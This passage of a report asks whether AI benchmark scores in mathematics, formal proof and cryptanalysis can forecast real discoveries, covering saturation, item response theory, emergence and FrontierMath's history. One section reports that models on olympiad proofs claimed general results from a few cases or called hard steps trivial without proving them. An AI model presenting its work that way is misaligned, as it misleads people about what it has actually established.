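# Can benchmark progress on formal reasoning forecast AI discoveries in mathematics and security research?

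## Benchmarks, formal reasoning and cryptanalysis: the background

Developers and outside testers measure large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, largely with problems that have checkable answers, such as hard mathematics, proofs that a computer can verify, and exercises in breaking into software. The question is whether the trend in these scores can be used to predict when models will produce results that specialists count as new, for example a theorem nobody had proved or a cryptographic attack nobody had published. Solving a set problem and finding a new result both take long chains of correct reasoning, but the person who set the problem already knew it had an answer, while a researcher usually doesn't know that in advance.

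### Benchmarks and scores

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. For each problem, the model submits a short program that produces its answer, and the scorer runs the program and compares the output with a reference answer. The score is the share of problems the model got right. As *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out, this single number leaves out much of the information in the transcripts of the model's attempts.

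A *formal reasoning task* here means, broadly, any task whose answer a fixed procedure can check. Examples include calculating a number, writing a proof in a computer language, and writing an attack that must work when run, but not writing an essay on the causes of a war. In security, the usual form is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide a secret string, the flag, behind a weakness in a system, and the model scores by submitting the flag.

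Benchmarks wear out. *Saturation* is the point at which the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn the idea into a formula. They take the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, and divide it by the gap's standard error, roughly the amount by which chance alone would move it:

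$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}}, \qquad \text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}$$

Here $m$ is an "effective" number of tasks, by default the square root of the real number, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. For an invented benchmark of 400 tasks, $m$ is 20. If the top five models score between 97% and 94%, $R$ is about 0.46 and the index is 0.81, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. If they score between 60% and 30%, $R$ is 2 and the index is about 0.02. The index depends heavily on the square root, since counting all 400 tasks would lower the first value from 0.81 to about 0.015.

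The index can be high even when models have plenty of room to improve on a benchmark. Five models that all score around 5% are as hard to separate as five near the ceiling, and Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation*. A benchmark also isn't saturated just because models match human scores, as long as the models' own scores still differ. Forecasters have to allow for the score curve flattening near the ceiling even if the models keep improving.

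The score also depends on the harness and the test-time budget. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it scaffolding and give the example of an external calculator. With one attached, long multiplication no longer tests the model's arithmetic. The *test-time budget* is the time, money or tokens that a model may use on one task, a token being a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Published FrontierMath tests have typically allowed about a million tokens per attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowed ten million, and fifty million on capture-the-flag tasks. They also let models resubmit answers, and in some runs told them whether each answer was right. These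 choices are legitimate, but a model that fails under a tight budget may only have run out of it, and a curve that joins tests with different budgets mixes the effect of better models with that of larger budgets. For that reason, McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores as a function of the budget.

Some evaluators report a *time horizon* instead of a percentage. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

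### Three ways of checking an answer

The simplest check compares the model's final answer with one the examiner already has, without checking the reasoning. A model gets the same mark whether it could prove its answer, guessed it from a pattern in the first few cases, or met the solution in its training data. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements begun at Google DeepMind, lists both guessing and exposure to solutions in training among its reasons for a different kind of test. A correct answer on a test marked this way also cannot be a discovery, because somebody has to know it beforehand.

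A *machine-checked proof* removes that limit. Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems together with their proofs, and a core program called the kernel checks every step. In the *Formal Conjectures* collection, an unsolved problem is a Lean theorem with the word "sorry" where the proof should be. The solver replaces that word with a proof, which counts if and only if the kernel accepts it without forbidden assumptions. Nobody needs to know the proof in advance, or even whether the statement is true, so the collection can include open conjectures, and it has 1,642 of them.

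The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (a closed interval, say) reaches its maximum somewhere on it. Without the condition that the set contains at least one point, the statement is false, because an empty set has no point at which to reach a maximum. Swapping two phrases turns "there is a point x at which the function is at least as high as at every point y" into "for every point y there is a point x at which the function is at least as high". This version is true but worthless, since one can take x to be y. Lean would accept a proof of it, and somebody could then cite it as a deep theorem.

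A slip in formalization can even turn a false conjecture into a true statement. The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that every finite *Sidon set*, a set of whole numbers whose differences are all distinct, extends to a *perfect difference set* modulo some positive number v. In a perfect difference set, every nonzero remainder on division by v occurs exactly once as a difference; {1, 2, 4} is one modulo 7. The conjecture is false. But arithmetic modulo 0 is ordinary arithmetic on the integers, and Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, note that every finite Sidon set does extend to an infinite perfect difference set in that case. A formal version that mistakenly allows v = 0 and infinite sets is therefore true.

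Errors like these are common enough that the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have had to fix 291 statements, even though they review every contribution by hand. They sort the errors by whether the person writing the Lean code mistranslated a clear sentence, the sentence left out conditions that mathematicians take for granted, or the source itself was wrong.

In security research, an attack can sometimes be checked by experiment. A *security game* is a formal test in which an attacker, allowed only certain queries, must recover a key, forge a message or meet another stated goal. A referee program generates a fresh secret, answers the permitted queries and checks the attacking program's output. Some games end in a yes-or-no guess, which would be right half the time by chance, so one win is weak evidence. For these games, *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026), a benchmark of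 attacks on cryptographic schemes, requires 17 wins in 20, which guessing achieves about 0.1% of the time. Success shows that the attack works against the implementation tested, but not whether the flaw is in the scheme or only in its code. Attacks that are too slow to run can't be tested this way.

None of these checks can establish that a result is new. Erdős first posed his conjecture in 1976 and offered $1,000 for an answer. But Marshall Hall had already published a counterexample in a well-known journal in 1947, which Alexeev and Mixon found by accident while writing up their own. To establish novelty, people who know where to look have to search the literature, and they sometimes miss things too.

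### Keys, ciphers and the cost of an attack

A *key* is a string of bits that controls a cryptographic scheme. A *block cipher* uses a secret key to turn a fixed-size block of data into an unreadable block of the same size, and anyone who holds the key can reverse the process. The best-known block cipher is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which works on blocks of 128 bits. A *digital signature* involves two keys. The owner signs a document with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A forger has to produce a valid signature without the private key. Signatures let a browser confirm that it has reached the right website and a device confirm that a software update comes from its maker.

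*Cryptanalysis* is the search for attacks on the mathematical design of such schemes. Cryptanalysts measure an attack by the number of basic operations it needs, such as trial encryptions, and write that number as a power of two. An attack of 2^64 operations, or about 18 billion billion, would take some 585 years on a machine that performs a billion a second, and about five hours on a million such machines. Adding one to the exponent doubles the work, so trying all 2^128 keys of a cipher with 128-bit keys would take the same million machines around 10^16 years.

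When designers claim 128 bits of security, they mean that last figure, so no attack should take fewer than about 2^128 operations. A *practical attack* takes few enough operations that it can be run, and so verified. A *theoretical attack* takes fewer operations on paper than the best known attack, but still too many to run. Fluri and colleagues give the example of an attack that takes 2^90 operations on a scheme with a claimed 128 bits of security. That is about 275 billion times fewer operations than the designers promised, but the million machines would still need about 39,000 years. Cryptographers still regard the scheme as broken, in the theoretical sense, because it is less secure than its designers claimed.

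Most block ciphers repeat one fairly simple step, the *round*, many times; AES in its 128-bit version has ten rounds. A *reduced-round cipher* is a version deliberately weakened by using fewer rounds, which cryptanalysts attack to measure the safety margin of the full cipher. The difficulty rises unevenly with the number of rounds. The best attacks that Fluri and colleagues list for AES take roughly 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. A machine doing a billion operations a second would finish the five-round attack instantly and the six-round attack in under twenty minutes, but the seven-round attack is out of reach of any computer. These uneven jumps make it hard to read a smooth trend from the number of rounds broken.

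How much an attack matters also depends on whether it exploits a design flaw or an implementation bug. A *design flaw* is a weakness in the scheme itself, so every correct program for the scheme has it. For example, a scheme might compute a tag to authenticate each message but leave the message's length out of the calculation, so that two different messages can have the same tag. An *implementation bug* is an error in one program, such as a loop that skips the last block of the message. A programmer can fix such a bug in an afternoon, but a design flaw may force everyone to replace the scheme in both hardware and software, which can take years.

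### How NIST contests expose schemes to attack

Mathematicians can rarely prove that a cipher or a digital signature is secure without assuming that some underlying problem is hard. Much of the confidence in a scheme comes from capable people having tried and failed to break it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises these attempts through public contests. It began with the contest of 1997 to 2000 that chose the AES cipher, and has since used the same approach for hash functions (which condense data into short fingerprints), ciphers for small devices, and *post-quantum* schemes, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

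The current contest for additional post-quantum signatures shows the steps. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) records that NIST published its call in September 2022 and had 50 submissions by June 2023. Each team had to supply a written specification, working code, test values, and a summary of the known attacks with estimates of the computing resources each would require. NIST admitted the 40 submissions that were complete, without judging their security, and posted them online for public examination. The schemes had to ensure that an attacker who could obtain signatures on messages of his choice still could not forge one on a new message. In the selection that followed, NIST weighed security most heavily, ahead of speed and size, and 14 schemes advanced in October 2024.

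NIST publicly asks outsiders to attack the schemes it is considering. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, a message to the contest's public mailing list, Liu (2025) encouraged readers to cryptanalyse the candidates and to look for errors in their specifications and security proofs. He said cryptanalysis had helped to decide earlier selections and had corrected mistakes in schemes that later became standards. According to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), nine schemes reached the third round in May 2026. Their teams may revise them, and NIST expects about two more years of review. The team behind one of the nine, HAWK, has withdrawn it, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page.

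### Why cryptanalysis suits the question

These contests have left well over a hundred real schemes with code, exact security claims and a public record of attacks, a resource that most fields of research lack. Nobody planted the weaknesses, unlike those in capture-the-flag exercises, and some went unnoticed for years. Cryptanalysis also draws on mathematical reasoning and security work, the two skills in which models have improved fastest on tests. A tester can give a model a scheme with a known break as an exam question, then one with no known break as a research problem, and check any practical attack on either by running it. Lean allows similar checking in mathematics, but the form of a proof can matter as well as its correctness. Fluri and colleagues argue that any working attack on a real scheme, by contrast, has direct consequences.

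Some attacks require too much computation to be checked by running them. If someone claims to have reduced the number of operations needed to attack seven-round AES from 2^100 to 2^95, other cryptanalysts must read the argument and check the estimate. Much expert work on the strongest ciphers is of this kind, which is one reason "expert level" in cryptanalysis can mean several things. Even if a model won every game that a referee program can run, it would remain unclear whether the model could do this work.

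## How a benchmark score could predict a discovery: a simple model

Any forecast that runs from test scores to research results needs an assumption about how one bears on the other. The simplest comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare pupils who sat different papers. *Item response theory* gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty, both on the same scale. With ability $a$ and difficulty $b$, the chance of a correct answer is

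$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

This is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and described in Baker's standard introduction, *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001). A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7, which raises a 1% chance to 2.7% and a 50% chance to 73%. A slightly richer version also gives each question a slope, because some questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others.

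Researchers have applied this approach to AI for years. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) treated AI systems as the pupils and video games as the questions. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fits the exact formula above to AI agents, counting each combination of model and harness as a separate test-taker. For a randomly chosen success and failure from its data, the fitted formula gives the success the higher chance about 94% of the time. That figure measures how well the formula describes existing results, which is easier than predicting new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a version with slopes to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.

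### A worked example

These numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose every task on a benchmark has difficulty 0 and every research problem has difficulty 6. The last column gives the chance of at least one success if a model makes one independent attempt at each of 100 research problems.

| Ability | Benchmark score | Chance on one research problem | Chance of at least one success in 100 |
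|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 12% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25% | 22% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.8% | 84% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 12% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 50% | over 99.9% |

So the first discovery can come well before the benchmark saturates, if people try enough problems. With 100 problems, a first success becomes more likely than not at an ability of about 1, which corresponds to a benchmark score of 74%. With 1,000 problems the score at that point is 22%, and with ten it is 97%. Each tenfold increase in the number of problems lowers the ability needed for a first success by about 2.3 units. If ability grows by 2 units a year, that is about 14 months, so a forecaster who ignores how many problems people try can be off by a year for that reason alone.

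Real problems also differ in difficulty, and the easiest tend to be solved first. If the average difficulty stays at 6, but ten of the 100 problems have difficulty 3 and the other ninety about 6.3, the chance of at least one success at ability 0 rises from 22% to 48%. A first discovery may therefore reveal a good deal about the easiest problem on the list but very little about a typical one.

Typical research problems get solved only after the benchmark has stopped being useful. As ability rises from 4 to 6, the chance of solving such a problem rises from 12% to 50%, while the benchmark score rises by 1.6 points. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, chance alone moves a score of 98% by about 1.3 points either way, and a couple of wrong reference answers would hide the rest of the gain. A perfect score is even less useful. Baker notes that the usual method then estimates the test-taker's ability as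 infinite, and that the software has to discard the case.

The forecast date also depends on the difficulty assigned to research. If models score 50% on the benchmark today and their ability grows by 2 units a year, they will have an even chance of solving a research problem of difficulty 6 in three years. If the true difficulty is 8, they will need four years. The benchmark scores would be the same in both cases, so measuring them more carefully would not reveal the mistake. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, which is not comparable with the one in this example, the ability of the best models grew by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), so an error of half a unit in difficulty would shift the forecast by almost a year.

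### Nobody has observed the difficulty of research

An examiner learns how hard a question is by seeing who gets it right. If nobody does, as with an open problem, its estimated difficulty is infinite, just as the estimated ability of a pupil who gets every question right is infinite. The data then show only that the question has been too hard for everyone so far.

Hard benchmarks already have a similar problem. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because nearly all the available scores were close to zero, where the curve is flat and many different difficulties fit about equally well. Overestimating difficulty makes a forecast too late.

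One way around this is to measure difficulty by how long a task takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses human completion time in place of an estimated difficulty, and *BRIDGE* (2026) ties the difficulty scale from item response theory to that time. This works only for tasks that somebody has finished. An open problem has no completion time, and its age is a poor substitute, because people may have worked on a fifty-year-old conjecture for decades or hardly at all. Some targets may also have no solution. If no attack on a cipher is better than trying every key, no level of ability will find one, and forecasters do not know in advance which ciphers are like this.

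### Attempts that succeed or fail together

The last column of the table assumes that the 100 attempts are independent. This is a standard requirement in item response theory, called *local independence*, which means that once ability and difficulty are fixed, success on one question does not make success on another more likely. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which applies the theory to proofs by language models, warns that some AI benchmarks may not meet this requirement.

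Research problems in one field may well not be independent either, because the same few methods often solve many of them. Suppose that all 100 problems need a certain idea, that the model has a 10% chance of having it, and that without it the model solves nothing. For the average chance per problem to stay at 1.8%, a model with the idea must have an 18% chance of solving each one. The expected number of solved problems is still 1.8, but the chance of solving at least one falls from 84% to 10%, because the model most likely makes no discoveries and otherwise makes about 18 together.

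If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with chance $p$, then the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested this with the Pythia language models on 128 competition mathematics problems and found the expected curve on each problem. The average success rate across all the problems improved much more slowly. A hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success on a problem with $p$ = 1%, but only a 1% chance on a problem with $p$ = 0.01%, so after a while nearly all the remaining failures come from a few very hard problems. Schaeffer and colleagues show that if the single-attempt chances are spread evenly from zero upwards, cutting the remaining failures to a tenth takes ten times as many attempts.

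Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, examined records of a small model that tried 500 mathematics problems 256 times each, in five separate sessions. After allowing for the difficulty of each problem, they found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem. The model produced the right answer at least once on 88% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on only 45%. The other 43 points are useful only if the correct answer can be recognised among the wrong ones. The Lean kernel can do that for a proof, and a referee program can do it for an attack that runs, so in those areas a laboratory can make discoveries by repeating attempts. For a theoretical attack on a cipher, human experts would have to read hundreds of candidate arguments.

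Repeated attempts help only if the chance of success is above zero, and a few attempts cannot settle whether it is. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a purely theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, constructs two cases with the same average success rate of 10% per attempt and the same correlation between attempts at the same task. In the first, every task has some chance of success, so enough attempts will eventually solve all of them. In the second, 47% of the tasks have no chance of success and the rest have a 19% chance per attempt, so the share solved can never exceed 53%. Yet after five attempts per task, 35% of tasks are solved in the first case and 34% in the second. The Rasch formula cannot represent the second case because its curve never reaches zero, so using it means assuming that enough attempts will solve any task.

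### When discovery needs a second ability

The formula also assumes that a single number describes what a model can do. According to Baker, an easy test and a hard test should give the same estimate of a person's ability, but only if all the questions on both measure the same trait. It is unclear whether research problems and benchmark tasks do. A researcher has to choose a problem that is worth solving and might be solvable, keep going for weeks without encouragement, and carry a plan through when parts of it fail. On a benchmark, the examiner has already chosen the problem. Even the tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which focuses on long tasks, mostly require much less context than an average task in the middle of a larger project.

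Versions of item response theory with several abilities exist. In the one that *Position* (2025) describes, each question has its own weights for the different abilities. A small invented case shows what this does to the forecast. Let $s$ be the ability to solve set problems and $r$ the ability to choose targets and carry plans through. The benchmark depends on $s$ alone, while a research problem depends on the average of the two:

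$$P_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad P_{\text{research}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\frac{s+r}{2}-6\right)}}$$

As long as $s$ and $r$ rise together, this gives the same numbers as the table, and no past data could distinguish the two versions. Now suppose both are at 0, and training on checkable tasks then raises $s$ by 2 units a year but $r$ by only 0.5. After three years the benchmark score is 99.8%, as the simple version predicted. But the chance on a research problem is 9.5% instead of 50%, and it takes almost two more years to reach 50%.

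The early discoveries would give little warning that the simple version is wrong. After one year, 100 independent tries would have a 58% chance of producing at least one success, while the simple version predicts 84%. A single success or failure isn't enough evidence to distinguish between the two. The first discovery could come when a forecaster expected it, and the forecast could still be badly wrong about the typical problem.

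Averaging can also overstate the chance of a discovery, because it lets strong problem-solving make up for missing persistence. If a discovery needs both, its chance is the product of the two. A model that solves 99% of well-posed problems but finds a promising target and sees it through only 2% of the time will make a discovery in just under 2% of its attempts, and getting better at solving can't raise that above 2%.

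Some evidence suggests that a single ability number doesn't fully explain even benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, than their overall ability predicted, and that several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which relies on images. Still, the single number predicted most scores well. How well it predicts anything outside benchmarks has to be tested, because the formula doesn't determine it.

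### Are sudden gains real?

So far the model has assumed that ability grows smoothly, so any sudden change comes from the shape of the curve. But in 2022, Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as abilities that smaller models lack and that appear abruptly once size or computing power passes some threshold. If research ability can jump in this way, a forecast that extends a steady trend will miss the jump.

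Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from the scoring rule. In a 50-step calculation that is marked right only if every step is right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time produces a correct answer 0.5% of the time. At 95% accuracy per step, it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99%, 61%. A fairly steady nine-point improvement in the underlying skill therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a hidden score rises gradually with model scale and a pass mark turns it into a jump from 0 to 1. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replotted the results with continuous measures, most of the jumps became smooth curves, although *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that they allowed that some jumps could be real.

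Other researchers then looked for jumps that remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. It recorded accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of all the probabilities. All three began to improve only after the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell below a certain level. The two continuous measures should have started to improve earlier if the pass mark alone had caused the jump.

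*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed. On a task of adding numbers longer than those in the training data, the models fell into two clusters, even when measured by the continuous error on the worst single token of each answer. The experiment can't show whether this also holds for large models. If it does, an average trend would not be enough to predict whether the next model will land in the upper or lower cluster.

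The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes the statistics behind the sceptical case. The test for a jump required the total rise in score to be more than 100 times the median step between successive models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a total rise of 85 points and a median step of 10. The ratio is only 8.5, so they fail the test even though the last step is 70 points. The survey also reports that jumps remain under other measures on some tasks, including modular arithmetic.

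*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported cases but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in the internal workings of models during a single training run. Researchers still don't know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

The scoring-rule explanation is less reassuring for discoveries than for exams. An examiner can choose to give partial credit, but in mathematics and cryptanalysis the subject itself sets the pass mark, because a proof with one false step does not establish its theorem and a forgery that fails verification is worthless. Discoveries can therefore appear suddenly even when a model's ability improves smoothly. On an exam, a forecaster can get early warning by tracking the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, but nobody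 knows the correct answer to an open problem. The best available substitute is to track partial progress on similar solved problems, which again assumes that solved and unsolved problems require the same abilities.

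## The record of scores in mathematics and formal proof

Mathematics has the longest series of test scores from which to try a forecast. Current models get nearly full marks on the tests used before 2025, so the scores from that period are now useful only as history, to show how long a benchmark used to last.

### From school problems to olympiads

In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that a good middle-school pupil can solve in two to eight steps. In one problem, a class has 120 students, two other classes each have an eighth as many, and the pupil has to find the total, 150. The best system at the time solved about 55% of the problems. GPT-4 reached 92% in 2023, which left little room to measure further improvement.

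Researchers at Berkeley published MATH in the same year, with 12,500 harder problems from high-school competitions. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that the best models initially scored about 5%, while computer science PhD students scored around 40%. OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% in 2024, so MATH was nearly saturated about three years after its release.

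The next target was the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants have nine hours over two days to write full proofs for six problems. In 2024 two Google systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal. They did not work under contest conditions, because people first translated the problems into formal language by hand and AlphaProof took three days to solve three of them. In 2025 experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six in ordinary language within the time limit, enough for a gold medal.

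*We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, by Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, argues that this apparently large one-year gain was weak evidence of progress. The five problems the systems solved happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. On the difficulty scale Epoch AI uses, three problems were rated 7, two were rated 8 and one was rated 9. Because the exam has only six problems a year, a forecast based on its scores depends heavily on how hard each one happens to be.

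### FrontierMath and its hardest tier

Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians to build FrontierMath, a test meant to remain useful as models improved, and launched it in November 2024. The original core set had 300 unpublished problems in three tiers, from hard undergraduate questions to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. At first, models solved less than 2% of the problems. The best single run reached 29% by October 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in March 2026.

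By then there was a fourth tier. Most of its 50 problems came from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent some weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a question that a program can mark. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, traces AI progress on this tier. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, models had solved three problems across all runs combined, and even those solutions rested on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Fourteen months after the release, AI had solved all the problems that remained in the set.

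| Date | System | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best model at launch | about 5% | original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | corrected |
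| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

Even within the original set, these systems did not all work under the same conditions. According to the log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI multiplied the token budget by ten in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens, and changed some scores in January 2026 after finding faults in two problems. The same page reports that three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 attempts failed for technical reasons and counted as wrong, so its 19% score could have been as high as 25%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before it* reports that testers had to enter the problems for GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website.

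The 48% in May came from the AI co-mathematician, a different kind of system whose harness coordinates several lines of work on a problem. AgentWiki's *FrontierMath* compares this score with the 19% that Gemini 3.1 Pro got without such help. Much of the rise to 48% may therefore come from the harness.

Chance also matters with so few problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six in a run on the ChatGPT website and six in a run on Epoch AI's harness, for a total of eight different problems.

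OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen many of its problems, including 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring, along with their solutions. If this access had helped its models, they should do better on those 28 than on the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not. On the lower tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Epoch AI considered neither difference statistically significant.

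### The correction of June 2026

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI found more errors than that while testing its models. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to review them one by one. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI warned that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of these errors were probably real.

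The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in the first three tiers, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. Together these make up 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. A problem can be faulty because its wording is ambiguous, its reference answer is wrong, or the scoring program rejects a correct answer. One of the published sample problems was misstated, and several models had correctly answered the question as printed.

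Such errors limited how high a model could score on the old versions. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems had errors, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would have scored 62%. The real limit may have been higher, since some of the errors may have been harmless, but the rise from 48% in May to 88% in June clearly reflects both a better model and a better answer key. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* has the same defect, because it compares Fable 5's score on the corrected set with the under 10% that Claude Opus 4.5 scored early in 2026.

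The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. Two are public and do not count towards the score, so each of the other 41 is worth 2.4 points, and 97.6% means 40 out of 41. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this up to 98%.) Epoch AI declared the tier saturated because Astra had solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Every problem has now been solved by at least one model, although no model has solved all of them in one run.

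### Right answers without proofs

FrontierMath grades only final answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, March 2025) measured how much worse models do when they have to write out proofs. Reasoning models were given the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest, before solutions could get into training data, and experienced judges graded the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 25% of the points. All the other models earned less than 5%, although several of them did well on the AIME, the qualifying exam for the same olympiad, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The judges found that some models claimed a general result after checking a few small cases, or called the hard step trivial without proving it, and a model can do either and still earn full marks on the AIME.

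Four months later, the two experimental systems won their gold medals at the IMO, where markers also grade written proofs. The testing project MathArena had judges mark public models on the same problems, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned only 31%. So the weakness was real in the spring of 2025, but by July at least two laboratories had unreleased systems that could overcome it at olympiad level.

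For FrontierMath there are only opinions on individual solutions. Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030* warned that problems with numerical answers may be solvable by brute force, even though their authors tried to prevent it. One commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, who had written problems for the benchmark, thought that its problems varied greatly in how easy the answers were to guess. He had taken care to make his own guess-proof but doubted that all the other authors had.

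Mathematicians' opinions of the solutions have become more favourable as the models improved. In January 2026 several mathematicians read GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions and mostly approved, though some found the explanations imprecise. Jay Pantone of Marquette University wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved. According to 量子位, he said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. His account is good evidence about one problem, but a panel of judges would have to mark all 41 solutions to support the same conclusion about the whole benchmark.

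### Proofs that Lean checks

A prover model writes its proofs in Lean, which checks them, so no person has to judge them. Suppose the model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean displays the *goal*, which is the statement still to prove, and the available facts. The model then enters a *tactic*, a command that changes the goal. It might first write the two numbers as 2m and 2n, which changes the goal to finding a whole number k with 2m + 2n = 2k. Next it tries k = m + n, and a built-in tactic for arithmetic finishes the proof. If it had tried k = mn, the arithmetic tactic would have failed, and the model would have had to go back a step and try something else.

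A hard problem has many plausible tactics at each step, and most of them don't lead to a proof. Some provers therefore keep a tree of unfinished proofs, and a second model estimates which branches are most promising. Others write the whole proof at once, then use Lean's error messages to revise it. Developers can also train a prover on its own successful proofs, because the kernel has already confirmed that they are correct. Such training data, which needs no human marking, is hard to get for proofs in ordinary language.

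The oldest widely used test of this kind is miniF2F, which Zheng, Han and Polu published in 2021. It has 488 school and olympiad problems written in formal language, half of them reserved for testing. Their best Lean prover solved 29% with eight attempts per problem. In April 2025 DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 88.9% with up to 8,192 attempts per problem, and in July ByteDance reported that its Seed-Prover had saturated the test. miniF2F took four years to saturate, a year longer than the MATH benchmark.

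PutnamBench, from 2024, is harder. It takes more than 600 problems from the Putnam competition, an annual exam for undergraduates in North America, and the first provers solved only a handful. The later scores rose quickly:

- DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of 658 in April 2025, or 7%.
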